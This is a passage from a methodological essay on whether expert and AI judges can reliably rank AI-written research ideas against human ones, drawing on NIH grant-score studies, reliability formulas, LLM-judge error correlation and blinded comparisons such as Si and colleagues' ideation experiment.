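| Winning a grant itself increases output, in comparisons with rejected applicants | Strengthens it |
| Better-scored grants get more money | Strengthens it |
| Reviewers and later readers favour the same famous names and fashionable topics | Strengthens it |

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, give the fullest account of the problems that weaken the link between scores and outcomes. Both worked at the NIH centre that runs most of its peer review, so they had a stake in the answer. They examined 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which the NIH funded 17.4%. Of the funded applications, 97% had percentiles of 30 or better. To show how such selection weakens a correlation, they cite a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed to select trainee pilots. Its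 scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, but this fell to 0.18 when only the top 13% of candidates entered training.

Range restriction only partly explains why NIH scores predict output so weakly. Applying the standard correction to Li and Agha's figures gives a correlation of about 0.25 across all applications. This is probably too high, because the correction assumes that output keeps falling at the same rate as scores get worse, and Li and Agha found that the relationship flattens. Even a correlation of 0.25 would leave about 94% of the variation in output unexplained.

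About 15% of the grants in Lindner and Nakamura's data were funded ahead of applications with better scores. NIH staff chose these grants individually and often negotiated changes before releasing the money. If a reviewer marks down a proposal for a bad experiment and the applicant then drops that experiment, the project may do well because the reviewer was right, but the original score stays in the records and looks like a mistake.

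Comparing funded with unfunded applicants widens the range of scores, but the outcomes then also reflect the effect of the money. That effect may be fairly small for established researchers. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* estimates that an NIH research grant leads to about one extra paper over five years, an increase of roughly 7%. It is harder to judge the projects that reviewers turned down, because often nobody carries them out. In another study of NIH panels, described in Kellogg Insight's *when the experts are biased*, Li instead counted papers based on the preliminary results in each application, since scientists tend to publish these whether or not they win the grant. But this tests whether reviewers can recognise good work that the applicant has already begun, which is easier than predicting what a new idea will yield.

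Some of reviewers' apparent skill comes from favoring applicants with strong track records. When Li and Agha adjusted for applicants' publication records, the citation gap shrank from 19.6% to 15.2%, and adjusting for career stage, earlier grants and institution barely changed it further. So about a quarter of the link with citations reflected who the applicants were. Citations also depend on the topic. Perlis (2025), in *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, found that papers, citations and patents differed substantially between research areas across 8,897 mental-health projects. These differences only add noise if reviewers ignore a topic's popularity, but if reviewers share the field's enthusiasm for it, their scores will predict citations without showing which project was better science.

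Lindner and Nakamura's most serious objection is that citations may be a poor measure of research quality. Scientists often cite a paper because it supports their argument, and striking positive results attract more citations than equally relevant studies that found little. Many of these striking results are exaggerated or false, including some cited more than a thousand times. Judged by citations, reviewers who favor bold claims would therefore look like better forecasters than reviewers who prefer careful projects with modest findings. This could make the estimate of how well reviewers predict outcomes too high or too low, depending on their tastes.

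Lindner and Nakamura argue that nobody has yet properly tested whether reviewers' scores predict how research turns out. A funder would have to pay for a random sample of applications across the whole range of scores, let the applicants carry out their projects as proposed, and check whether the findings were valid as well as influential. This standard is reasonable, but it means the NIH has relied on its scores for decades without good evidence that they predict results.

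### What carries over to AI-written ideas

The safest lesson for AI-written ideas is that experts are more useful for rejecting bad ones than for picking the best of the good ones. The NeurIPS papers and the Danish proposals support this more clearly than the NIH data do. Li and Agha found that better percentile scores were not associated with fewer little-cited papers, and that reviewers did best at the very top. But their data included few weak applications, so they had little chance to see how well reviewers reject bad work.

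Most comparisons between AI and human ideas require the harder kind of judgment, because trained researchers write the human ideas and the AI system has often filtered its own. If both sets are competent, a modest difference in average scores falls in the range where reviewers' scores have been least predictive of how research turns out.

Blinding also hides the investigator's record, which predicts later output fairly well. So the result from Li and Agha that should carry over to blinded review is the one adjusted for the investigator's CV, in which a clearly worse score went with 14.8% fewer citations. Even that assumes experts can judge AI-written proposals as well as they judge human ones. Every proposal in these studies came from people who expected to do the work themselves and presumably had some idea of whether they could.

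The choice of judges may matter more than their number. If Franzoni and colleagues are right, an evaluation of AI ideas in immunology needs immunologists who work on the same problem, because a distinguished biologist from another area may predict no better than chance. The specialists' doubts would also deserve more weight than their enthusiasm, which is a problem for studies that mainly report the share of AI ideas experts would like to pursue.

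Researchers can avoid many of the problems with citations by carrying out the ideas and measuring the results directly. However, they would have to test nearly a thousand ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09 between expert scores and results, the size found in the NIH data. If the correlation were 0.25, they would need about 120. Direct experimental results may be less noisy than citation counts, in which case fewer ideas would be enough.

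## How much can averaging many judges repair?

When judges disagree, the obvious remedy is to ask more of them and average their scores. This works well against some errors and not at all against others, so it helps to split a score into parts:

score = quality of the idea + shared bias + individual error

Quality is what the organisers want to measure. Shared bias is how much judges in general overrate or underrate an idea, perhaps because the text is long or the topic fashionable. Individual error is the part of the score specific to one judge on one occasion, including honest differences of opinion. A judge who is harsh about everything adds a fourth part, but this cancels out when comparing AI-written and human-written ideas if every judge scores the same mix of both.

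Suppose an idea deserves a 5, judges overrate it by one point on average, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. With four judges, the standard deviation of the average is 0.8, and with sixteen it is 0.4. Quadrupling the number of judges halves the effect of individual errors but leaves the shared one-point error unchanged, so the average approaches 6 as the panel grows.

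Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of that 6 is bias. In the NeurIPS data, for instance, the part of a score that Cortes and Lawrence attributed to the paper's quality would include any bias the reviewers shared.

### What extra judges buy

Reliability has the same blind spot. A shared bias raises or lowers an idea's score whoever reads it, so it counts as variation between items. With that in mind, the effect of a bigger panel is easy to calculate. If one judge's scores have reliability r, averaging k judges divides the variance of the individual errors by k, and the result is the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910:

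reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For r = 0.2, near the low end of what funders see, the average of three judges has a reliability of 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. Averaging twelve judges raises it to 0.75, and sixteen to 0.8. The table also includes r = 0.08, implied by Forscher and colleagues' study of 412 scientists, and r = 0.34, which other researchers found for journal manuscripts and for a random sample of NIH applications.

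| One judge | Average of three | Average of twelve | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 46 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 16 |
| 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 8 |

The formula holds only if the added judges are as good as the first ones and the judges make their errors independently. Once judges have talked to each other, their errors are no longer independent. Erosheva and colleagues showed that range restriction can also push r to zero. When that happens, no realistic panel is large enough to rank the items.

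Unreliable scores also correlate less with anything else, including later success. *Attenuation* is the usual name for this effect. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, give the standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the outcome measure)

The ratings of a single judge with a reliability of 0.2 therefore can't have a correlation above √0.2, or about 0.45, even with a perfectly measured outcome that depends entirely on what the judges are trying to assess. Averaging the ratings of three such judges raises this ceiling to 0.65, and averaging sixteen raises it to 0.89. If the outcome measure has a reliability of only 0.5, the ceiling for three judges drops to 0.46.

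Individual reviewers' errors explain some of the poor forecasting by grant reviewers, but probably not much of it. Across all NIH applications, a generous estimate of the correlation between scores and citations is about 0.25. If the scores have a reliability of 0.61, the figure Erosheva and colleagues found for three NIH reviewers, then removing all individual error would raise the correlation only to about 0.32. Noise in the citation counts may also lower the measured correlation somewhat.

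The "true" correlation in the formula is the correlation between the outcome and whatever the judges share, including their biases. It therefore shows how well the average of an unlimited panel would predict the outcome with those biases intact. If half of the variation that judges share came from a bias unrelated to quality, that average would have a reliability of 1 but a correlation of only 0.71 with the quality of the ideas.

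### When judges make the same mistakes

Shared error is easiest to measure with AI judges, because researchers can give them thousands of questions that already have an accepted answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine LLMs from seven model families to decide, for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The accepted answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

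People who assemble panels like this one usually rely, knowingly or not, on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than wrong and the voters err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the panel grows. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with these models' error rates would be right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. Even the panel's unanimous votes were right only 90.9% of the time.

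Kohli calculates the number of effective votes from k judges as k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ), where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Kohli's formula differs from the Spearman–Brown formula only by the r in the numerator. In Spearman–Brown, a high correlation between judges is a good sign because it is assumed to come from real differences between the items, whereas in Kohli's formula it is a bad sign because it comes from shared mistakes. Kohli could separate the two only by having an answer key. Research ideas usually have no key, so the same level of agreement could come from either source.

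Human experts may well be more independent of one another than LLMs, which learn from much the same text. Kohli's figures for human annotators are higher than those for LLMs, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three sets of questions. But the comparison favors the annotators, because any mistake that most of them made became the accepted answer. A benchmark that treats the majority verdict of experts as the correct answer would hide their shared biases in the same way.

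### From agreement to accuracy

When judges compare ideas in pairs, suppose one idea in each pair really is better, and each judge independently picks it with probability p. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Turned round, this gives the accuracy of a judge from how often judges agree:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score AI-written research proposals. Before the researchers discussed them, their preferences within a pair agreed 53% of the time. This implies a p of about 0.62, although 53% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement of 61% implies a p of about 0.73. Two judges who are each somewhat better than chance agree only slightly more often than chance, because a mistake by either one alone makes them disagree.

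When agreement is near 50%, small chance variations in it greatly change the estimate of how often each judge is right. The 53% agreement rate comes from 370 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least five percentage points. The true rate could be 50%, which would mean that the judges were guessing, or 58%, which would mean that each was right 70% of the time.

If the errors really are independent, voting repairs a good deal. With p = 0.62, a majority of three judges is right 68% of the time, a majority of nine 77%, and a majority of 25 nearly 90%. But most studies report the win rate from individual verdicts, and this stays close to 50% even when the AI system is far superior. Suppose AI ideas are truly better in 80% of pairs. Judges with p = 0.62 will choose the AI idea in 62% of those pairs, and by mistake in 38% of the others:

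0.80 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.38 = 0.57

So a system that beats human researchers four times out of five would get a win rate of 57% from these judges. They would need about 360 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that the system was ahead, while perfect judges would need about 20.

A 57% win rate implies superiority in 80% of pairs only if every pair is equally hard, every judge is equally good, and the judges share no bias. Suppose instead that 6% of the pairs are so lopsided that every judge gets them right, and the judges guess at random on the rest. They will still agree 53% of the time, but their accuracy will also be only 53%. The 62% accuracy inferred from 53% agreement is therefore the best case. Judges who pick the better idea only 38% of the time also agree on 53% of pairs, so agreement alone cannot show whether judges favor better ideas or worse ones.

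A shared bias can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Suppose that in 40% of pairs, one text has a feature that every judge likes but that is unrelated to its quality. In the other pairs, the judges are independent and right 62% of the time, as before. Agreement rises from 53% to 72%, and the formula would put the judges' accuracy at 83%. Their actual accuracy falls to 57%, because they are right only half the time in the pairs with the feature. If the text with this feature is always the AI-written one, AI ideas will win 70% of the comparisons even though they are no better than the human ones.

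### Why group averages can be solid when single verdicts are not

Many psychological effects show up in almost any small experiment but hardly distinguish one person from another. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and are slower when the word "red" is in blue ink than when the word "blue" is. Even small samples consistently show the average slowdown, yet when the same people repeat the test, their individual slowdowns often match poorly. Krajcsi explains that reliability depends on the ratio of real differences to noise, while the ability to detect an average effect depends on their sum. If the ideas being judged were very similar, the reliability of their scores would be low, but a gap between two groups would, if anything, be easier to detect.

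The 2024 comparison of AI and human ideas by Si and colleagues shows that averages can reveal a difference between groups even when single reviews are unreliable. In their statistical model, the variance between ideas from the same source was 0.41 for novelty, while the total variance of the scores was about 3. That implies a reliability of roughly 0.13 for a single review. Reliability on the other four scales was between about 0.08 and 0.15, as low as the lowest found in studies of grant review. If a reader compared one novelty score for an AI idea with one for a human idea, the AI idea would score higher only about 62% of the time, excluding ties. Yet with 49 ideas in each group, the average gap of 0.76 points was nearly three times its standard error.

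Karvelis and Diaconescu argue that unreliable scores matter even when the question is about groups, contrary to what some researchers conclude from cases like this. Random error doesn't bias the gap in points, but it spreads out the scores, so the gap looks smaller when researchers divide it by the standard deviation to compare studies. If the scores have reliability r, the divided gap is multiplied by √r, which is 0.45 for r = 0.2, and a study with one review per idea then needs five times as many ideas to detect it. In the data from Si and colleagues, the novelty gap is a modest 0.4 standard deviations of the raw scores but about 1.2 standard deviations once random error is removed from the spread. The second figure is more meaningful, although it includes any bias that the reviewers shared.

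### Ideas are the units that count

Nearly every study of this kind collects several reviews per idea, and it is easy to treat each review as a separate piece of evidence. But a fifth review of the same proposal mostly adds information about that proposal. If an AI system happened to produce two brilliant ideas among its twenty, every reviewer who reads them will be responding to the same piece of luck. With n ideas in each group and k reviews per idea, the standard error of the gap between the groups is

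√(2(σ²idea + σ²error/k) / n)

where σ²idea is the variance between ideas from the same source and σ²error is the variance of the individual errors. More reviews reduce only the error term, while more ideas reduce both. Take scores with a standard deviation of 1.8, about what Si and colleagues found, and r = 0.2. The total variance is 3.24, of which 0.65 comes from the ideas and 2.59 from individual error. A budget of 80 reviews per group then gives the following:

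| Ideas per group | Reviews per idea | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.25 |

Reviewing eighty ideas once each provides almost as much information as having the whole profession review twenty ideas. An analyst who counted 80 reviews of 20 ideas as 80 separate results would report 0.28 instead of the correct 0.36, because those reviews provide only as much information as 50 independent ones. For choosing a single idea to fund, it is better to spend the money on more reviews of each idea than on reviewing more ideas.

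Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, warned that studies seldom account for the words or pictures they use being only a sample of those they might have used. Si and colleagues addressed this problem by running their tests three ways, with reviews, ideas or reviewers as the units. AI ideas scored higher on novelty in all three. For excitement, the AI advantage was significant with reviews as the units (p = 0.04) but not with ideas (p = 0.08), so the novelty result deserves more trust. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), other researchers carried out some of the ideas. Human ideas then scored significantly higher on four measures with the 181 reviews as the units, but on none with the 43 ideas as the units.

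The number of judges can matter too. The formula treats each judge's errors as unrelated from one idea to the next, but a judge who happens to like how LLMs write will make the same error on every AI text. If the same four people read everything, their personal tastes may decide the result, however many ideas there are. This is less of a worry for Si and colleagues, who had 79 reviewers.

With enough experts and comparisons, even a long ranking can be stable. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons between ideas from 14 LLMs and ten research agents, which are LLM-based systems that work through a task in several steps. When two experts judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Yet a ranking of the systems based on a random half of the experts correlated at 0.98 with the full ranking. Each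 system had taken part in about 500 comparisons, enough to average out a lot of noise.

The single verdicts may be less noisy than 56.8% suggests. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, which would require about 80% agreement if experts simply chose between two ideas. They could also answer that the ideas were tied or both bad, so many of the mismatches may have been between a narrow win and a tie. The ranking also looks slightly more stable than it is, because both versions include votes from the same half of the experts. More seriously, dropping judges at random can't reveal a bias that they all share. If computer scientists overrate polished ideas, each half of the panel will overrate them equally, and the ranking will be just as stable.

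Such a bias does the most damage when it affects one source's texts more than the other's, because then adding more ideas doesn't help either. Suppose AI ideas are no better than human ones, but judges in general add half a point for some feature of the AI texts. With the variances above and one review per idea, a study with 80 ideas per group would find a significant preference for AI about 40% of the time. A study with 400 ideas per group would look better, but it would find such a preference 98% of the time.

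Now suppose there is no bias and AI ideas really are half a point better. A study with 20 ideas per group and four reviews per idea would miss the difference about 70% of the time, and its organisers might report that experts saw no difference between AI-written and human-written science.

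## What do experts respond to besides the worth of an idea?

Averaging experts' judgements can't remove a bias that most of them share, so it matters which biases they have and whether those biases favour AI-written or human-written ideas. Much of the evidence comes from the survey by Bao and colleagues, which asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses about the questions behind their own papers.

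### Ideas that resemble the judge's own

The survey started from 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each preprint, an LLM extracted the puzzle it addressed, the background, and the authors' hypotheses. Bao and colleagues then gave only the puzzle and background to 26 LLMs and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had stated. They invited the papers' authors to rate five of the LLMs' hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, producing 25,139 sets of ratings.

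The analysis compared hypotheses rated by the same person to find out what made scientists willing to pursue them. Each extra point for probability of being true went with 0.31 more points of willingness on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists favoured probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones. This slightly overstates their result, because novelty also raised willingness when the other ratings were equal, though by less than half as much as probability did.

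Preferring probable hypotheses may be reasonable. A scientist with a year of funding may need a result, even though confirming what everyone expects teaches the field little. The preference was strongest in biology and medicine, which Bao and colleagues suggest is because failed experiments there cost so much. If so, a scientist's willingness to pursue an idea partly reflects whether they can afford for it to fail.

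Resemblance to the scientist's own hypotheses had a separate effect. Bao and colleagues measured it with a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 as the closest match. An increase of 0.1 in this similarity was associated with ratings 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and 0.32 lower for novelty. When all three ratings were the same, the increase was associated with 0.13 more points of willingness. Including the effects through the ratings, the total was roughly 0.23 points, so more than half of the attraction of familiar ideas came from something the three ratings did not capture.

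Some of this may be good judgment. The scientists had already studied these puzzles and often knew how their own hypotheses had fared, so they had reason to think similar ones were likely to be right. They had also presumably chosen their hypotheses because they thought they were the best available. But an expert in a blind comparison who prefers whatever is closest to their own work will favour the source that stays closest to the habits of the field. That source could be the human writers, who were trained in the field, or the AI system, since LLMs without a separate reasoning stage tended to propose similar hypotheses to one another in the survey. (Reasoning models were as varied as the human writers.) Blinding doesn't prevent this, because the judge is reacting to the idea rather than to the name on it.

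Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI-written hypotheses, even though seniority made no significant difference to how scientists rated them. The gap in willingness between the least and the most cited scientists in a field was only 0.16 points out of nine. When Bao and colleagues let the gap differ between fields, it was about 0.5 points in social science, 0.06 in biology, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.12 in medicine. A rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that none of the last three differs significantly from zero.

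All the respondents knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, so Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate reactions to an idea from reactions to its label. This is less of a problem for the results on probability and resemblance, which compare hypotheses with the same label, but it makes the seniority result hard to interpret. If senior scientists distrust AI, the effect favours human work and blinding would remove it. If they are too busy with their own research to take up anyone else's ideas, they would be just as reluctant to pursue a colleague's hypothesis, and a comparison between AI and human ideas would be unaffected. The respondents didn't rate hypotheses from other scientists, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

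### How far blinding hides the source

In a physics study, Liu and colleagues tested whether blinding hid who wrote each plan. The four human reviewers gave similar scores to AI-written and human-written plans, but they correctly identified 79% of the AI-written plans and 72% of the human-written ones. The best reviewer was right 88% of the time and the worst 59%. Each of the eight projects had one plan by a researcher and three by AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek), and similarities among the AI-written plans may have made authorship easier to identify.

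When reviewers can identify AI-written plans this often, blinding removes only about half of the bias. Suppose that reviewers take one point off any plan they believe an AI wrote. The AI-written plans then lose 0.79 points on average, and the human-written ones lose 0.28, because reviewers mistake 28% of them for AI. This biases the comparison against AI by 0.51 points, compared with a full point if every plan had carried its author's name. If reviewers could only guess, as in the small pilot by Si and colleagues, both groups would lose the same amount and there would be no bias. Reviewers who are enthusiastic about AI and add a point instead would bias the comparison in its favor by the same amount.

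The human reviewers guessed the source of each plan before they scored it, which may have given the guess more influence than usual. Liu and colleagues tried the reverse order only with an AI reviewer, and saw no change. Even if plans that reviewers took for AI-written had lower scores, it would be hard to know why. Reviewers might have marked a plan down because it seemed AI-written, or guessed that it was AI-written because it seemed weak.

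The reviewers' explanations show why it is hard to hide whether an AI wrote a plan. They suspected an AI when a plan looked "too clean", followed a tidy five-step structure, cited nothing, set timelines in round numbers or listed irrelevant methods. They took a plan for human when it cited particular papers, used insider jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs", or kept to a narrow, feasible goal. Rewriting every plan in one style would hide the tidy structure and the jargon. But reviewers are supposed to notice faults such as unrealistic timelines and irrelevant methods, so editing those out would change the work being evaluated.

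Software finds the differences even more easily. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) found that AI-written research was easy to tell from human-written research by titles alone. Given both titles and abstracts, a classifier was right 98.6% of the time for texts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 97.6% for texts by GPT-4o. In the physics study, the two strongest AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, identified the source of all 32 plans, although a smaller model spotted only 67% of the AI-written ones. So AI-written and human-written texts can differ consistently even when a panel of experts can't say which is which, and those differences could still influence the panel's scores.

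### Polished prose

Fluent writing gives an AI system an obvious advantage. Bao and colleagues warn that an idea may sound original only because its phrasing is unfamiliar. The physics study is a useful test because the AI and human writers started from the same idea, so their plans could differ only in the proposed method and the quality of the writing.

The AI reviewers strongly preferred the AI-written plans. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written plans an average of 4.47 out of 5 and the human-written plans 3.59. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47, respectively. The table shows the gap on each criterion, averaged across the three AI writers. A positive number means the AI-written plans scored higher.

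| Criterion | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 |
| Resources and tools | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 |
| Choice of methods | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 |

The AI reviewers' preference was largest for clarity and resources, where a neat sequence of phases and a long list of tools would help most, and roughly half as large for methods and feasibility. This suggests they were rewarding a style of writing, as Liu and colleagues believe, but the scores alone can't prove it because nobody carried out the plans to see which reviewers were right. Both AI reviewers gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans, so they didn't favour models from their own company.

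Other AI judges also favor LLM-written hypotheses. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rated LLM-written hypotheses 7.30 out of 9 for novelty and the scientists' own 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Removing names can't prevent this, because an AI judge can still react to the style of a text.

The evidence that human experts reward polish is much weaker. In the physics study, they scored the AI-written plans only 0.08 points higher for clarity, though the study had eight human-written plans and could have missed a larger effect. Reviewers may also have enjoyed the clear writing but trusted it less, since several treated very clean text as a sign of AI. If polish does affect human experts, it probably favours AI work. Having an LLM rewrite everything in one style would address that better than removing names, but the rewriting may change the human-written texts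 more than the AI-written ones.

Liu and colleagues also found that the result depended on how much care the human writers had taken. Human reviewers preferred the human-written plan in five of the eight projects. In one of the other three, on gravitational waves, the human-written plan scored only 2.4, and leaving it out would raise the human average from 3.52 to 3.68. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the score of the human-written plan and the AI advantage on the same project. However, a correlation of about −0.9 would appear even if the AI and human scores were unrelated, because the AI advantage is the AI score minus the human score. Still, careless human entries make an AI system look good, and blinding doesn't correct for this.

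### Novelty and distance from the judge's field

Experts may also be biased against new ideas, or against ideas from their own specialty. The best evidence on both comes from a grant competition at a leading research university. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. Because assignment was random, the lower scores from specialists can't be explained by their having received worse proposals. The result on novelty is less secure, because the researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, and very novel proposals may have had other weaknesses.

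The result on expertise can be reconciled with the survey, in which scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, because the two studies made different comparisons. Boudreau and colleagues compared specialists with outsiders, while the survey compared hypotheses that were all about the scientist's own puzzle. Specialists may be strict about work in their field because they see more of its faults, and still prefer the approach they would have taken. The studies also asked different questions, and a scientist can admire a rival's proposal without wanting to spend two years on it.

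A later study of journals found no bias against novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, analysed more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that papers rarely cite together. The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts overall, and the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. Conventional manuscripts had a larger advantage, with a rate 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. A manuscript can score well on both measures if most of its references are ordinary and a few combinations are unusual.

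Much of the advantage of novel manuscripts came from editors, who sent them out for review more often and accepted them more often than less novel ones that reviewers liked equally. Across the journals as a whole, reviewers' recommendations had little to do with novelty, so the advantage doesn't show that expert reviewers like it. Reviewers were more positive about the most novel manuscripts only at the physics journals.

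Teplitskiy and colleagues note that many studies of research funding do find a preference for conservative projects. One possible reason for the difference from manuscript review is that a manuscript contains results, which can persuade a sceptical reader, while backing a proposal means taking a risk. The ideas in most comparisons between AI and human researchers have no results yet, so grant review is the better guide. If experts mark down very novel proposals, they penalise whichever source produces more of them. In the comparison by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, so this bias would have lowered the overall scores the same reviewers gave those ideas. Blinding wouldn't remove this bias. Experts' strictness towards their own field is easier to deal with, because it affects AI-written and human-written ideas equally if each expert reads both on the same topics.

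### Overlap with earlier papers

Experts can also mistake an old idea for a new one. Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to presume the ideas came from existing papers and look for the source. The experts judged that 24% of the documents had copied a method outright or borrowed substantially from earlier work without credit, and researchers who had written the earlier papers confirmed these cases. The share was 36% when unconfirmed cases were included. Another 32% of the documents overlapped partly with earlier work.

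Forty of the documents came from Si and colleagues' system, whose ideas experts had rated as more novel than human ones. The experts who gave those ratings spent about 32 minutes on each review and had no reason to suspect copying, while the experts who searched for sources often spent over an hour on a single document. Experts are much more likely to miss overlap with somebody else's paper than with their own. They easily notice the latter, as the survey by Bao and colleagues shows, where scientists gave lower novelty ratings to hypotheses like theirs.

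When Gupta and Pruthi submitted the paper to a conference, one reviewer objected that experts who presume plagiarism may find it too readily, and that these experts had chosen which documents to read. Gupta and Pruthi replied that a programmer who assumes some code contains bugs will also find more of them, and anyone can then check that the bugs are real. This is a good answer to the charge that the experts imagined the overlap, since the earlier papers' authors confirmed it, but it doesn't show that 24% is a typical rate. Gupta had started with ten example papers published in earlier studies and found substantial overlap in six, though some of those six may have received lower scores after checking. Up to half of the 12 confirmed cases could therefore have come from these examples.

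The more serious objection was that no expert had searched human-written papers in the same way. In response, Gupta and Pruthi used an LLM to look for complaints of plagiarism in the ordinary peer reviews of papers submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017. The rates ran from 0.8% to 6.3%, well below 24%. But this comparison is unfair by their own argument that reviewers who aren't looking for plagiarism miss it. A directed search might have found much more overlap in the human-written papers.

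In contrast, *IdeaTaste* (2026) used an automated comparison and found that human papers from 2026 repeated earlier approaches and research plans many times more often than AI-written proposals did. This is partly because research groups continue their own earlier projects, which is normal science and not plagiarism, and the study warns that its result doesn't mean the AI proposals are more original. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* argues that AI systems that work in several steps are less prone to plagiarism, because six experts rated many of their plans as novel. This evidence is weaker, since Gupta and Pruthi call expert ratings of novelty into question and the study didn't search for overlap with earlier work.

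Experts can overlook borrowed ideas, but it isn't clear whether they overlook more of them in AI-written work. If they do, their novelty scores favour AI-written work. Blinding might make this bias worse, since an expert who knew that an AI had written a proposal might search harder for its source.

Automatic checks could help, but when Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven older ones in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, those that caught the most unoriginal proposals also tended to reject the most ideas that researchers later published. Their own tool, which compares a proposal with earlier papers claim by claim, caught 97% of published papers that an LLM had disguised as new proposals and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of ideas that researchers later carried out. In the test with disguised papers, though, the tool had to consider at most 20 papers, and the source was always among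 them. The detectors that Gupta and Pruthi tested failed mainly because they didn't find the right paper.

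## What happened when ideas that experts had rated were carried out?

Reviewers can miss an earlier paper or overrate a fashionable idea, and neither error is visible in their scores. Carrying out the ideas is a harder test, and Si and colleagues planned for it from the start. In 2024 they had experts rate human and AI ideas without knowing the source, and they kept every idea small enough for one researcher to test within three months. In 2025 they paid other researchers to carry out 43 of those ideas, then had different experts review the results. The two papers are best read as one experiment, with scores from before and after the ideas were carried out.

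### The ratings before execution

All the ideas were about prompting, which means getting better answers from an LLM by changing its instructions rather than the model itself. One human idea used four copies of an LLM to keep dangerous knowledge from users. The first copy decided whether a question touched a forbidden topic, the second answered harmless questions, the third deflected the others, and the fourth checked the reply. Projects like this need little computing hardware, which made the second half of the experiment affordable.

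Forty-nine language-processing researchers each had ten days to write one idea. They earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five ideas that reviewers liked best, and spent 5.5 hours on average. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas, including 24 who had also written one, so 104 people took part in all.

The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. For each of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or social bias, the system looked up papers and wrote 4,000 rough ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked these in a tournament, with the same model picking the better proposal in each pair, and the top-ranked ideas went to the reviewers. Si also hand-picked a second set of 49 from the same output.

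The two sets of proposals matched in topic and writing style, and Si checked that the human proposals had lost nothing when an LLM rewrote them. However, the AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones, so a reviewer who takes detail as a sign of quality could have favoured them.

The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.62 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.86. The overall scores were nearly equal (4.83 for the AI ideas and 4.69 for the human ones), though the AI ideas Si had picked by hand averaged 5.32. The human writers had probably not submitted their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

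To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, then checked how often the other half put those ideas on the same side. Averaged over 20 random splits, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. The comparison is a little unfair, because each idea had only two to four reviewers, so a half could be one person. But the test used only the highest- and lowest-rated ideas, which should be the easiest to tell apart.

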